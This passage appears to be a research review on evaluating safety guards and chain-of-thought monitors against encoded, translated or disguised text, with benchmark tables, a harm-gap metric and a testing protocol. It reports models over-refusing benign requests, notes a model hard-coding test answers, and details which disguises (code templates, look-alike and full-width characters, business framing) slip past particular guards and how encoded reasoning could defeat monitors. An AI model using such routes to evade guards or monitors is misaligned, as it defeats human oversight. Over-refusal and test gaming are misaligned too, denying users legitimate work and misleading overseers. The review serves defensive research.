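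Developers can close the mismatch for particular forms. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it remained vulnerable to other attacks. Anthropic later trained input classifiers to block ciphers in much the same way. The hypothesis therefore describes a recurring problem more than a permanent one, since each new ability can let a model understand a form that its safety training did not cover.

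### The same requests in plain text and in code

Guard models are language models too, so the same mismatch could occur inside a guard. A controlled comparison in *Blind, Not Weak* suggests that it does. The researchers gave five guards (WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner-VL) harmful requests in plain text, then the same requests inside a program-completion template.

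The five guards blocked 97.4% of the plain requests and 43.4% of the wrapped ones. The drop was far too large to be chance for four of them (p ≤ 1.3 × 10⁻¹²), while the fifth, Llama Guard 3, blocked 94% of both. If the overall figures weight the guards equally, the other four's average block rate fell from about 98% to about 31%.

All five guards have 7 or 8 billion parameters, about as many as the 7-billion-parameter target that completed the programs, so matching the target's size was not enough to detect the requests. The comparison does not show exactly why the guards failed, because the template both splits the request into pieces and surrounds it with code.

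Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of harmful requests both in plain text and in the code wrapper, but the share of benign requests it flagged rose from 10% to 61%. The difference between the two rates fell from 84 percentage points to 33, so it could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, but much less well. It probably flagged some harmful requests because of the code itself, so the steady 94% could hide a reduced ability to interpret the requests.

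A guard that handles one encoding well may do badly on another. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a harmful answer, with no guard and with each guard screening its prompts.

| Form of the request | No guard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | ThinkGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 59 | 45 | 2 | 41 | 25 | 61 |
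| Set theory | 47 | 12 | 34 | 17 | 42 | 43 |
| Formal logic | 26 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 21 | 20 |
| Base64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 stopped nearly all the code attacks but missed most of the set-theory ones, while WildGuard did the reverse. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but this did not help it with code. Its rate of 61% was slightly above the rate with no guard, but each figure comes from a single run on 100 requests, so the result is best read as no effect. The target rarely gave a harmful answer to Base64 requests even with no guard, so the low Base64 figures don't show that the guards worked.

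### Text that looks abnormal

Most encoded text looks strange even to someone who can't read it, whereas a good paraphrase looks like any other sentence, so a classifier has to judge it by its meaning. The drop from 4.8 to 2.1 characters per token is large enough that Zychlinski and Kainan build a filter on that measure alone. A classifier could likewise flag a Base64 message because of its form, without decoding it.

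A flag on an encoded request is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a flag on a paraphrase, and Llama Guard 3's response to code shows why a tester needs harmless text in the same encoding for comparison. With most of the other encodings, however, there is little sign that guards react to form alone. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flagged almost none of the Base64 and cipher requests, even when a sentence announced the encoding.

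Form is also a less reliable clue for some encodings than for others. Program code is everyday text for many users, so a filter that looks for odd tokens may miss a request hidden in it. Software can easily find look-alike and invisible characters, but some have ordinary uses. Di Cristofaro describes the zero-width joiner, an invisible character that combines several symbols into a single emoji, such as a woman juggling. A classifier that treated every invisible character as a disguise would flag a friendly message for containing such an emoji.

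## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The target model writes the reasoning trace that a reasoning monitor reads, whereas users write prompts. Content monitors check the trace for harmful material, while misbehaviour monitors check it for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a task or deceiving its user.

A content monitor and a misbehaviour monitor can give opposite verdicts on the same trace and both be right. Suppose a model that is writing a program reasons, "The tests only try three inputs, so I'll just store those three answers." The content monitor should pass this because the text is harmless to read, but the misbehaviour monitor should flag it. If a model spells out how to make a poison in its reasoning, then decides it shouldn't help and refuses, the content monitor should flag the trace and the misbehaviour monitor should probably pass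 it.

A content monitor's label describes the text, so a translation that keeps the meaning keeps the label. A misbehaviour monitor's label describes what the model did, so it stays correct even if a translation loses half the trace. But if the translation has removed the evidence of misbehaviour, the monitor's failure to detect it isn't an error. The tester therefore has to check that the evidence survived as well as the label.

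### What changes from prompt filtering

Reasoning traces can be much longer than the texts in ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. For *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected traces that reached 3,000 tokens or more, while the benchmark texts have about 500 at most. Traces also contain words such as "wait" and "however" more often, because the model tries ideas and abandons them.

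Even a harmful trace contains a good deal of harmless text. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled every sentence in 1,018 traces that contained harmful reasoning and averaged 56 sentences each. About 69% of the sentences moved the model towards a harmful answer, 8.5% resisted one and the rest were neutral. A sentence's role can depend on what follows it. For example, a remark that an activity is illegal counts as caution if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help.

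A monitor that reads a trace in short pieces loses this context, but it may still do better than one that reads the whole trace at once. Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens and flagged a trace if a guard flagged any window. WildGuard's F1 rose from 63.9 to 85.3 out of 100, and Llama Guard 4's from 50.7 to 76.7. But each extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If a guard had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless window, it would flag 26% of harmless 3,000-token traces.

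The form of a trace can also change without any user disguising it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, occasionally switches to Chinese regardless of the user's language. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes a trace to help the model produce a good answer, whereas a monitor later uses it to predict something else about the model's behaviour. Ordinary training therefore does nothing to preserve details that only the monitor needs.

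They demonstrated this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. A language model then scored its reasoning traces from 0 to 4 for how readable and complete they were. After 200 training steps, the average score fell fairly little, from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the answer recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Shortening a trace removes some of its content, so it isn't a meaning-preserving transformation. But the result does show that the traces a monitor reads after the next round of training may differ from those it was tested on.

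### Guard models on reasoning traces

TRACE, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gives the broadest comparison of content monitors. Its 1,993 prompts, in English and Chinese, cover nine risk categories and ten kinds of attack, and 57% are labelled unsafe. Four reasoning models answered them: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. This produced 5,000 triples of prompt, reasoning trace and final answer. Three larger models labelled each part by majority vote, and people labelled cases where those models could not quote valid evidence.

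The researchers then ran 18 guard models on every part. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for nine of the models. The last column covers only traces that followed an encoded prompt.

| Guard | Prompts | Answers | Traces | Traces after encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.27 | 86.11 | 84.26 | 38.85 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.17 | 84.15 | 82.57 | 15.25 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.43 | 83.64 | 75.73 | 3.70 |
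| Qwen3Guard 4B | 88.31 | 83.05 | 72.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85.47 | 81.52 | 71.79 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.14 | 65.95 | 63.08 | 1.90 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.37 | 69.86 | 59.63 | 22.67 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.47 | 57.88 | 59.02 | 55.47 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.35 | 50.38 | 53.92 | 55.47 |

Alibaba's guard YuFeng-XGuard 8B had the best F1 on traces, at 84.26. It missed 13.65% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones, or about one in six. Across all 18 guards, F1 averaged 75.75 on prompts, 70.53 on answers and 66.31 on traces.

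Part of the gap between prompts and traces comes from the metric. F1 falls when fewer items are unsafe, and only 46% of the traces were. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would score about 2 points lower on the traces for that reason alone. That could explain half of YuFeng-XGuard's 4-point gap but very little of WildGuard's 27-point gap. It can't explain the gap between traces and answers, because nearly the same share of answers (45%) were unsafe.

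Wu and colleagues also discarded every case that lacked a trace or an answer. Four models and 1,993 prompts should produce 7,972 triples, but more than a third are absent. The models had a limit of 6,000 tokens. If most of the missing cases reached that limit, the benchmark leaves out the longest traces, which may be the hardest to judge.

Moderation tools can also miss unsafe content in short reasoning traces. In an earlier test by Li and colleagues, all six tools had lower F1 on traces than on answers, with drops of up to 35 points. They did very badly on traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the median length was 182 tokens. Even among traces of at most 128 tokens, the tools caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Claude had often framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping the details that someone could misuse. The tools seem to have shown their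 familiar dependence on wording, which in this case came from the target model.

### Encoded prompts are not encoded traces

The last column of the table is only indirect evidence about how reasoning monitors perform when somebody rewrites a trace. Two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 0.00, so they caught none of the unsafe traces in this group. But the benchmark applied Base64, Caesar ciphers and similar schemes to the prompts, and the traces that the models then wrote could take any form.

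Each guard read the prompt along with the trace, so the encoded prompt itself may have lowered the scores. The trace may also have lowered them by copying out parts of the code or working through it letter by letter. Running the guards again on the same traces, with the plain prompts in place of the encoded ones, would be a simple way to separate these causes.

The labels in this group are also doubtful. The two ShieldGemma models have identical scores, overall and in each language, as they would if both flagged everything. In that case, their recall was 1 and the share of items labelled unsafe equals F1/(2 − F1), which is 38% for the traces and 31% for the encoded prompts. Yet all the attack prompts came from a collection of unsafe requests, so the models that supplied the labels may have failed to decode many of them. That could also explain why traces were labelled unsafe more often than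 prompts here, while the reverse was true in the benchmark as a whole, since a trace can restate a decoded request in plain words.

TRACE doesn't test translation either. All 18 guards had higher F1 on the Chinese traces than on the English ones, but the benchmark sampled its prompts separately in each language, so the two sets do not contain the same requests.

### How readable current reasoning is

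Another group of studies measures the traces instead of the guards. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to score a trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Across five models from 2025, average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. The researchers scored only correct answers to hard problems, so these figures describe honest problem-solving and don't measure how often a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

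They also rewrote good traces to check that the scores responded. Base64, ROT13, a fictional language and switching languages every few words all cut legibility to between 0% and 50%. The scoring rules guarantee much of this drop, because legibility requires the trace to be in the language of the prompt. In an example from the scoring instructions, a complete proof in German that a triangle's longest side is 5 should get 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because the question was in English. A low legibility score therefore doesn't show that a monitor couldn't read the trace, and monitors still haven't been tested on transformed traces. The researchers chose the strict rule because an unexpected change of language is an anomaly that a monitor should flag.

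Other evaluations measure whether a monitor can detect a particular influence on the model. For example, a tester might give a model a problem with and without an inserted hint and ask the monitor to identify when the hint changed the result. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by the hint only if it occurs with the hint and would not have occurred without it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the usual score as the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

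Developers have begun to report tests of how easily new models' reasoning can be monitored. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash and finds that they are equally good at revealing the full steps of a task, such as the lemmas behind a proof. Comparisons like this show which model's reasoning is easier to monitor as written, but not whether a monitor would reach the same verdict if that reasoning were translated.

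A model's reasoning trace may affect its answer more in low-resource languages. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, changed one word in the reasoning of four small open models and measured how often the answer changed. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the edit changed about 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models seem to rely on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. However, only 35% of the models' Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English, and the researchers did not test any monitors. Yoruba traces might contain more useful evidence for a monitor, but the monitor might still read Yoruba badly.

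### Usable by the model, readable by the monitor

Since training mostly rewards results, it isn't obvious why traces should stay readable at all. One common argument is based on necessity:

1. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out intermediate steps.
2. If the model completes such a task, the trace must contain those steps in a form that the model can use.
3. A monitor that reads the trace can therefore find them.

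The third step also assumes that the monitor can read any form the model can use. This is the same problem as the decode gap, except that the target model now writes the text as well as reading it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two main ways this kind of monitoring can fail, which are that the model encodes its reasoning or writes no reasoning at all. The paper suggests that a separate system might translate encoded reasoning into readable text, though that system would also have to be reliable.

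Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the extra premise can be false. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems where a program can check every step. Some models learned from traces in which the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences had been shuffled. These models wrote scrambled openings too, and none of their traces passed the check. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, they still answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. The scrambled trace clearly helped the model answer correctly, although no person could follow its opening.

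A readable trace can also be wrong. Models trained only on valid traces got 58% of the hardest problems right, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of the invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic, so a monitor would have to compare them with the original problem to find the fault. The results show that a useful trace doesn't have to be readable. They are weak evidence of how often current large models write this way, because the models tested have only 124 million parameters and the researchers scrambled the training data on purpose.

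The argument from necessity also applies only to misbehaviour that requires some reasoning. A model can tell a simple lie without planning it in writing.

### Tests that rewrite the trace

Li and colleagues tested content monitors directly by rewriting 100 harmful reasoning traces in five ways: swapping sensitive words, restructuring sentences, inserting random characters, translating parts of the text and changing the style. ReasoningShield-3B, a guard they had trained on reasoning traces, flagged 87.3% of the 500 rewrites, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 33.3%.

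They interpret Llama Guard 4's result as a significant drop, but they give no score for the same traces before rewriting. The 200 ordinary traces in the window experiment allow a rough comparison. On those, Llama Guard 4's F1 of 50.7 implies a recall of at least 34%, and ReasoningShield-3B's 92.5 implies at least 86%. Both guards could therefore have done about as well on the rewritten traces as on ordinary ones, and Llama Guard 4 may simply be poor at reading traces. The test also had no harmless traces, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Because the results pool five kinds of rewriting, they don't isolate the effect of translation.

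No comparable test of misbehaviour monitors is known, so the claim that translation or paraphrase would change their verdicts rests on an analogy with guard models that read prompts and answers. The analogy is reasonable for content monitors, which are often the same guard models, but weaker for misbehaviour monitors, which may be large general models with detailed instructions. Those instructions can greatly affect performance. In Li and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o's F1 on traces from open models was 76.0 with Llama Guard 3's instructions and 87.8 with instructions written for traces.

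Anyone who runs the missing test will need to check carefully that the rewritten traces keep their original meaning. Resck and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model paraphrase parts of their traces, and the paraphrases changed the final answer twice as often as replacing a word with its opposite did. The researchers concluded that the paraphrases had substantially altered the reasoning, and classed them as corruption.

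## Scoring the test so that blocking everything does not pass

A guard's block rate on Li and colleagues' harmful rewritten traces doesn't show whether it recognised the harm or rejected text that looked odd. Adding harmless text to the test doesn't solve this if the tester reports only F1, because a guard that flags everything can still have a fairly high F1.

### The harm gap

A better approach is to put harmless requests through the same transformation and compare the two refusal rates. The harm gap is the difference between them:

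Δ = r_harmful − r_benign

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones has a harm gap of 0.80. A model that refuses everything has a gap of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. The benign requests should match the harmful ones in topic, so that subject matter alone can't produce a gap.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured the gap for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset, each with a harmless counterpart on the same theme. They gave the models each request in three forms: plain, inside an attack template, and inside the template with look-alike characters. The template is a sentence stating that the request is encoded. The look-alike version swaps 21 Latin letters for Cyrillic ones. GPT-5 mini judged whether each response was a refusal.

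| Model | Plain, harmful refused | Plain, benign refused | Plain gap | Look-alike, harmful refused | Look-alike, benign refused | Look-alike gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

The four models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful look-alike requests, so they seem almost equally safe on that measure alone. Their refusal rates on the benign requests ranged from 30% to 99%. Llama refused harmful and benign requests equally often, while Qwen answered most of the benign ones.

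Mistral's results would be the most misleading if the test included only harmful requests, because the disguise would appear to make the model much safer. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. The gap between the two rates shrank slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

The models could usually read the encoded text, so failure to read it does not explain most of the refusals. When asked to restate the harmful look-alike requests, they succeeded on 88% to 98%, and three of the four did about equally well on the benign ones. However, the judge counted responses as refusals not only when they explicitly declined, but also when they were irrelevant or merely repeated the encoded text. Llama repeated the text 11 times for one group of 100 look-alike requests and 26 times for the other. Excluding these repetitions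 changed its gap by only 0.002, but some of the 99% still reflects a failure to engage with the request.

Testing only harmful requests can also hide progress. Tülu's developers released the model at three successive stages of training. Between the first and the last, refusals of harmful look-alike requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could look like a slight loss of safety. But refusals of benign ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the gap between the two refusal rates more than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.46. The gap on plain text grew by about as much, from 0.55 to 0.80, so the disguise still reduced the gap by roughly as much as before.

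Few researchers run this control. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform a prompt, and only one reported how often harmless text transformed in the same way was refused or flagged.

### Template or characters

Encoded requests differ from plain ones in both their characters and the announcement around them. The template condition separates these effects. The change from plain text to the template is due to the announcement, and any further change is due to the characters. The next table gives the harm gaps from a separate run, so a few values differ slightly from those above.

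| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The template alone, with no letters changed, removed most of Llama's gap and raised its refusals of benign requests from 10% to 83%. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and changing the characters caused nearly all of the loss. Without the middle column, both losses would look like effects of the encoding.

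The template condition is slightly odd because it introduces ordinary text as if it were encoded. This mismatch may cause some of Llama's refusals. A neutral introduction of about the same length would be a useful extra check.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematical formulas. Llama's gap was 0.18 with these, compared with 0.00 for look-alikes in the same run, and Qwen's was 0.77 compared with 0.59. Mistral refused all 200 requests, but it couldn't read the letters at all, so its refusals don't show whether it can recognise harm in them.

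The loss therefore depends on the combination of model and encoding. Whether the model can read the characters explains Mistral's result. The template's wording may also have had some effect, since it names the encoding, but the study doesn't establish why the other models' results differed.

Tülu's harm gap was similar for the two encodings, at 0.42 with look-alikes and 0.38 with bold letters, but its refusal rates were very different. It refused 93% of harmful and 51% of benign requests with look-alikes, compared with 44% and 6% with bold letters. The harm gap alone would not show that Tülu let through more than half of the harmful requests in bold, so a tester should always report both refusal rates beside it.

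### The same controls for a classifier

These figures measure refusals by target models, so they are not evidence about guards. A tester can apply the design to a classifier by counting flags instead of refusals. The harm gap then equals recall minus the false-positive rate, both measured on text in the same form. The template condition is still useful because a guard may also react to a sentence announcing an encoding.

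Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report most of the necessary figures in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for their small Russian and English guard of the same name. They applied eight transformations to about 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests on matching topics. The gaps in the table are calculated from the error rates they report.

| Form of the request | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harm gap | Used in training? |
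|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 5.3% | 0.91 | – |
| All lower case | 95.4% | 3.3% | 0.92 | No |
| All capitals | 93.0% | 17.3% | 0.76 | No |
| Random capitals | 86.4% | 19.3% | 0.67 | Yes |
| Inserted symbols | 90.1% | 8.4% | 0.82 | Yes |
| Replaced symbols | 87.8% | 12.7% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Latin spelling | 91.9% | 13.1% | 0.79 | Yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 87.5% | 26.2% | 0.61 | Yes |
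| Informal rewrite | 69.3% | 10.7% | 0.59 | No |

Wrong-layout text is Russian typed with the keyboard set to English, so the word for "hello" comes out as "ghbdtn". On harmful requests alone, the guard handles this text far better than informal rewrites. But it also flags more than a quarter of the harmless wrong-layout requests, so the gap between recall and false-alarm rate is almost the same for both kinds of text. Similarly, capital letters reduce recall by only 2.9 percentage points but more than triple the false alarms.

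The researchers used this dataset while developing the guard, so the results may overstate how well it works. Informal rewriting is also the transformation most likely to have changed the meaning of some texts.

Harmless controls are equally useful when researchers use a guard to score another model's answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard to test whether harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. After fine-tuning, the guard flagged 12.7 percentage points more of the Korean answers to attack prompts. Its verdicts on answers to harmless prompts also changed. If that change was entirely a reaction to the style of the fine-tuned answers, correcting for it would reduce the rise on attack prompts to 7.2 points.

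### Average and ensemble success

A separate score for each transformation doesn't show how well an attacker would do by choosing among them. The ensemble success rate measures this. For N harmful requests, let s_T(i) be 1 if request i gets through under transformation T, and 0 otherwise:

ensemble success rate = (1/N) × Σ_i max_T s_T(i)

The maximum is 1 if at least one transformation works on the request. Suppose a tester applies three transformations to four harmful requests:

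| Request | Paraphrase | Translation | Encoding | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Through | Blocked | Blocked | Through |
| B | Blocked | Through | Blocked | Through |
| C | Blocked | Blocked | Through | Through |
| D | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Success rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

The average success rate is 25% and the ensemble success rate is 75%. If all three transformations had worked only on request A, the average would still be 25%, but the ensemble rate would drop to 25%. The average therefore can't show whether the transformations exploit the same weakness or different ones.

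The difference can be just as large in practice. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues ran eleven attacks against two models that accept both text and images. With the best of five guards, the attacks succeeded an average of 17% of the time against one model and 20% against the other. The ensemble success rates, which count a request if any of the attacks succeeded on it, were 66% and 82%. Eleven independent attacks with a 17% success rate would have an ensemble rate of about 87%, so the attacks overlapped only somewhat. Six of the eleven hid the request in an image, which most of the guards could not read, so a system that accepts only text should be less exposed.

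The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers strengthened a defence that paraphrases each prompt several times and takes a vote, average success fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, while ensemble success rose from 81% to 83%. The rise is only two requests out of 100, so it may be noise.

A guard that flags everything has an ensemble success rate of zero, so this measure needs benign controls too. A tester who counts only the guard's verdicts should also leave out transformations that the target model can't read. Otherwise a single unreadable cipher could push the rate to 100% without putting anyone at risk.

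### New prompts and familiar ones

A guard may also do well on a test because its training data contained the prompts or close copies of them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models for signs of this on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young describes this drop as consistent with overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly with contamination (test prompts leaking into the training data).

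The two sets contain very different proportions of harmful prompts, which makes the accuracies hard to compare. The public set has about 800 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones, and the new set has 135 and 10. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, while a guard that flagged nothing would score 38% and 7%.

This difference explains most of the drop for some guards. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Its accuracy would have fallen by about 24 percentage points even if it had recognised harm equally well in both sets.

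The same calculation gives Qwen3Guard a drop of only about 3 points, so its decline needs another explanation. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new harmful ones.

The new prompts were also harder. Many frame a request as academic research or corporate security work, whereas the harm in public benchmark prompts tends to be explicit. In one published example, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A real vendor might ask the same thing, so it isn't obvious that a guard should flag the message without more context. The best guard caught only a quarter of the business-framed prompts. Guards from several developers all failed on them, so the framing seems more likely to be the main cause than contamination of one guard's training data.

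Contamination doesn't always raise a score much. Oblakov and colleagues found that 21.3% of the prompts in one English benchmark overlapped with their guard's training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and a stricter removal lowered it to 0.809. Their guard may have memorised less than others, so this result doesn't rule out that contamination inflated Qwen3Guard's score.

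A detector can also do worse on an unfamiliar source without having memorised any test prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes for Llama-3.1-8B on 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.997 on new prompts from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could easily have learned the style of each source.

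*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop, from an F1 of 1.000 on a familiar benchmark to 0.000 on JailbreakBench, and treats it as evidence that the detector had memorised the familiar benchmark. The score may instead have dropped because ProtectAI's detector is designed to find prompt injection, whereas JailbreakBench contains harmful requests. In Fomin's tests, what appears to be the same detector flagged 0% of harmful requests.

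Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A clearer test would use old and new requests, each in both plain and professional wording. If a guard caught the old plain requests but missed equally blunt new ones, contamination or overfitting would be the better explanation. If it caught both but missed the professional versions, the wording would be the cause. Young's new prompts changed the content and the wording together, so the 57-point drop doesn't measure sensitivity to meaning-preserving transformations.

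### A protocol

The following test works with any classifier to which a tester can send text.

1. Write down the policy, then collect several hundred harmful requests and a benign request on the same topic for each. Include benign requests with alarming words, since easy controls can hide failures, as they did for probes in low-resource languages. Write some of the requests from scratch. This reduces the risk of contamination but does not remove it: *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds, only one of which a private test set addresses.

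2. Choose transformations of several types and keep some out of the classifier's training and tuning. Familiarity can make a large difference. When Oblakov and colleagues removed wrong-layout text from the training data of an earlier version of their guard, the share of harmful wrong-layout requests that it missed rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. A tester who controls the training can also adapt Fomin's method and leave out one transformation at a time.

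3. Check that the correct label survived. Decode exact encodings and compare them with the originals. For paraphrases and translations, ask people to label the new text without showing them the old label. Remove failed pairs before running the classifier, and report how many each transformation lost.

4. Set the threshold on a separate sample of ordinary benign messages, preferably from real users, and use it for every form. Don't pick the best setting afterwards. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use whichever of the strict and loose modes scored higher on each benchmark, but an operator has to choose one in advance. For a prompted judge, fix the instructions as well. Fomin found that four versions of a judge's prompt caught between 11% and 93% of one type of attack, with false-positive rates of 1.4% and 18.9% at those extremes.

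5. Run the harmful and benign requests in plain form, in any template without the transformation, and in transformed form. Add a version with a trivial change in spacing to estimate noise. If the classifier's verdicts vary between runs, repeat the whole test.

6. Check whether the target model can read each transformation, using both harmful and benign requests. Where possible, look at its answers as well as its attempts to restate the text, because a model may follow an encoded request that it fails to restate.

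7. For each form, report the share of harmful and benign requests flagged, the harm gap and the uncertainty in all three. Count responses without a usable verdict separately. When Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guards, one gave no usable verdict on 24.6% of a dataset. To support a claimed false-positive rate below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 benign messages in that form with no false alarms at all.

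8. Report the average and ensemble success rates on the harmful requests, and list the transformations they cover. Calculate both rates once for the full set and once for the transformations held back in step 2.

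## Restoring text to a plain form before classifying it

When a classifier fails on full-width letters, its operator can use a small program to convert them to ordinary letters before classification, instead of retraining the classifier. This step, called canonicalization, applies a function C to a message x before the classifier f, so the verdict is f(C(x)) instead of f(x).

A useful C has to satisfy three conditions:

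1. Equivalent texts come out the same: C(T(x)) = C(x) for every transformation T that the system is supposed to handle. The classifier then receives identical input, so its verdict can't depend on the transformation.
2. Harmful content stays visible. If x is harmful, f can still recognise the harm in C(x).
3. Harmless text doesn't come out looking harmful.

A function can easily satisfy two of these requirements while failing the third. Deleting every message treats equivalent texts alike and never makes a harmless one look harmful, but it also removes any harm the classifier should detect. Replacing every message with the same threat would keep harmful messages detectable and still treat equivalent texts alike, but harmless messages would look harmful too.

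The operator also has to decide whether the target model reads the original message or C(x). If it reads the original, mistakes in C affect only the verdict. If it reads C(x), a disguise that C has removed can no longer influence the target, but users may get answers to questions slightly different from the ones they asked.

### Unicode normalization

The simplest kind of canonicalization works on single characters. Di Cristofaro describes two kinds of equivalence defined by Unicode, the standard that assigns code points to characters. Canonically equivalent characters, such as an "é" stored as one character and an "e" followed by an accent, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility-equivalent characters, such as "a" and the full-width "ａ", share an abstract meaning but may look different.

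Most programming languages can convert text to a standard form called NFKC. The conversion replaces compatibility variants with their plain equivalents, then joins letters and accents where a combined character exists. The table shows its effect on five versions of "bread".

| Version | How it stores the "a" | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | U+FF41 | "bread" in ordinary letters |
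| Mathematical bold letters | U+1D41A | "bread" in ordinary letters |
| Cyrillic look-alike | U+0430 | Unchanged |
| Zero-width spaces between letters | U+0061, with U+200B on each side | Unchanged |
| Acute accent added to the "a" | U+0061 followed by U+0301 | "breád", with one combined character |

The Cyrillic "а" stays because Unicode treats it as a different letter.

NFKC would make a large difference for some guards. In *Unread or Unenforced*, WildGuard flagged 99 of 100 harmful requests in plain text and none in full-width letters. After NFKC, the full-width requests would match the plain ones except for the sentence announcing the encoding, so WildGuard should flag most of the 99 again. NFKC would not help with the 25 look-alike requests that WildGuard missed.

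Converting look-alikes requires a separate table of confusable characters, which the Unicode Consortium also publishes. Applying it to every word can damage ordinary text. For example, the Russian word "сор" ("litter") would become "cop", because all three of its letters resemble Latin letters. A safer rule converts only words that mix alphabets, though it misses words written entirely in look-alikes.

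Deleting invisible characters causes similar problems. It splits emoji joined by a zero-width joiner, and it misspells the many Persian words that contain an invisible character. Even NFKC can change the meaning of a text, since it turns "10⁵ bacteria" into "105 bacteria".

These side effects matter little if only the classifier reads the cleaned text, so character normalization is a low-risk first step. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, recommends normalizing input and isolating the system's own instructions to counter bypasses seen in a 2024 security competition, including character codes and split words.

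### Translation into English

Most safety classifiers work best in English, so a system can translate each message into English and classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compares this approach with classifying the original text, using human-labelled toxicity data in 17 languages.

The best translation pipeline had a higher AUROC than the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers had been trained on other kinds of data. It had a higher AUROC in only three of seven languages when compared with classifiers fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Translation is therefore a good option for an operator who has no labelled examples in a language, but training on such examples is often better.

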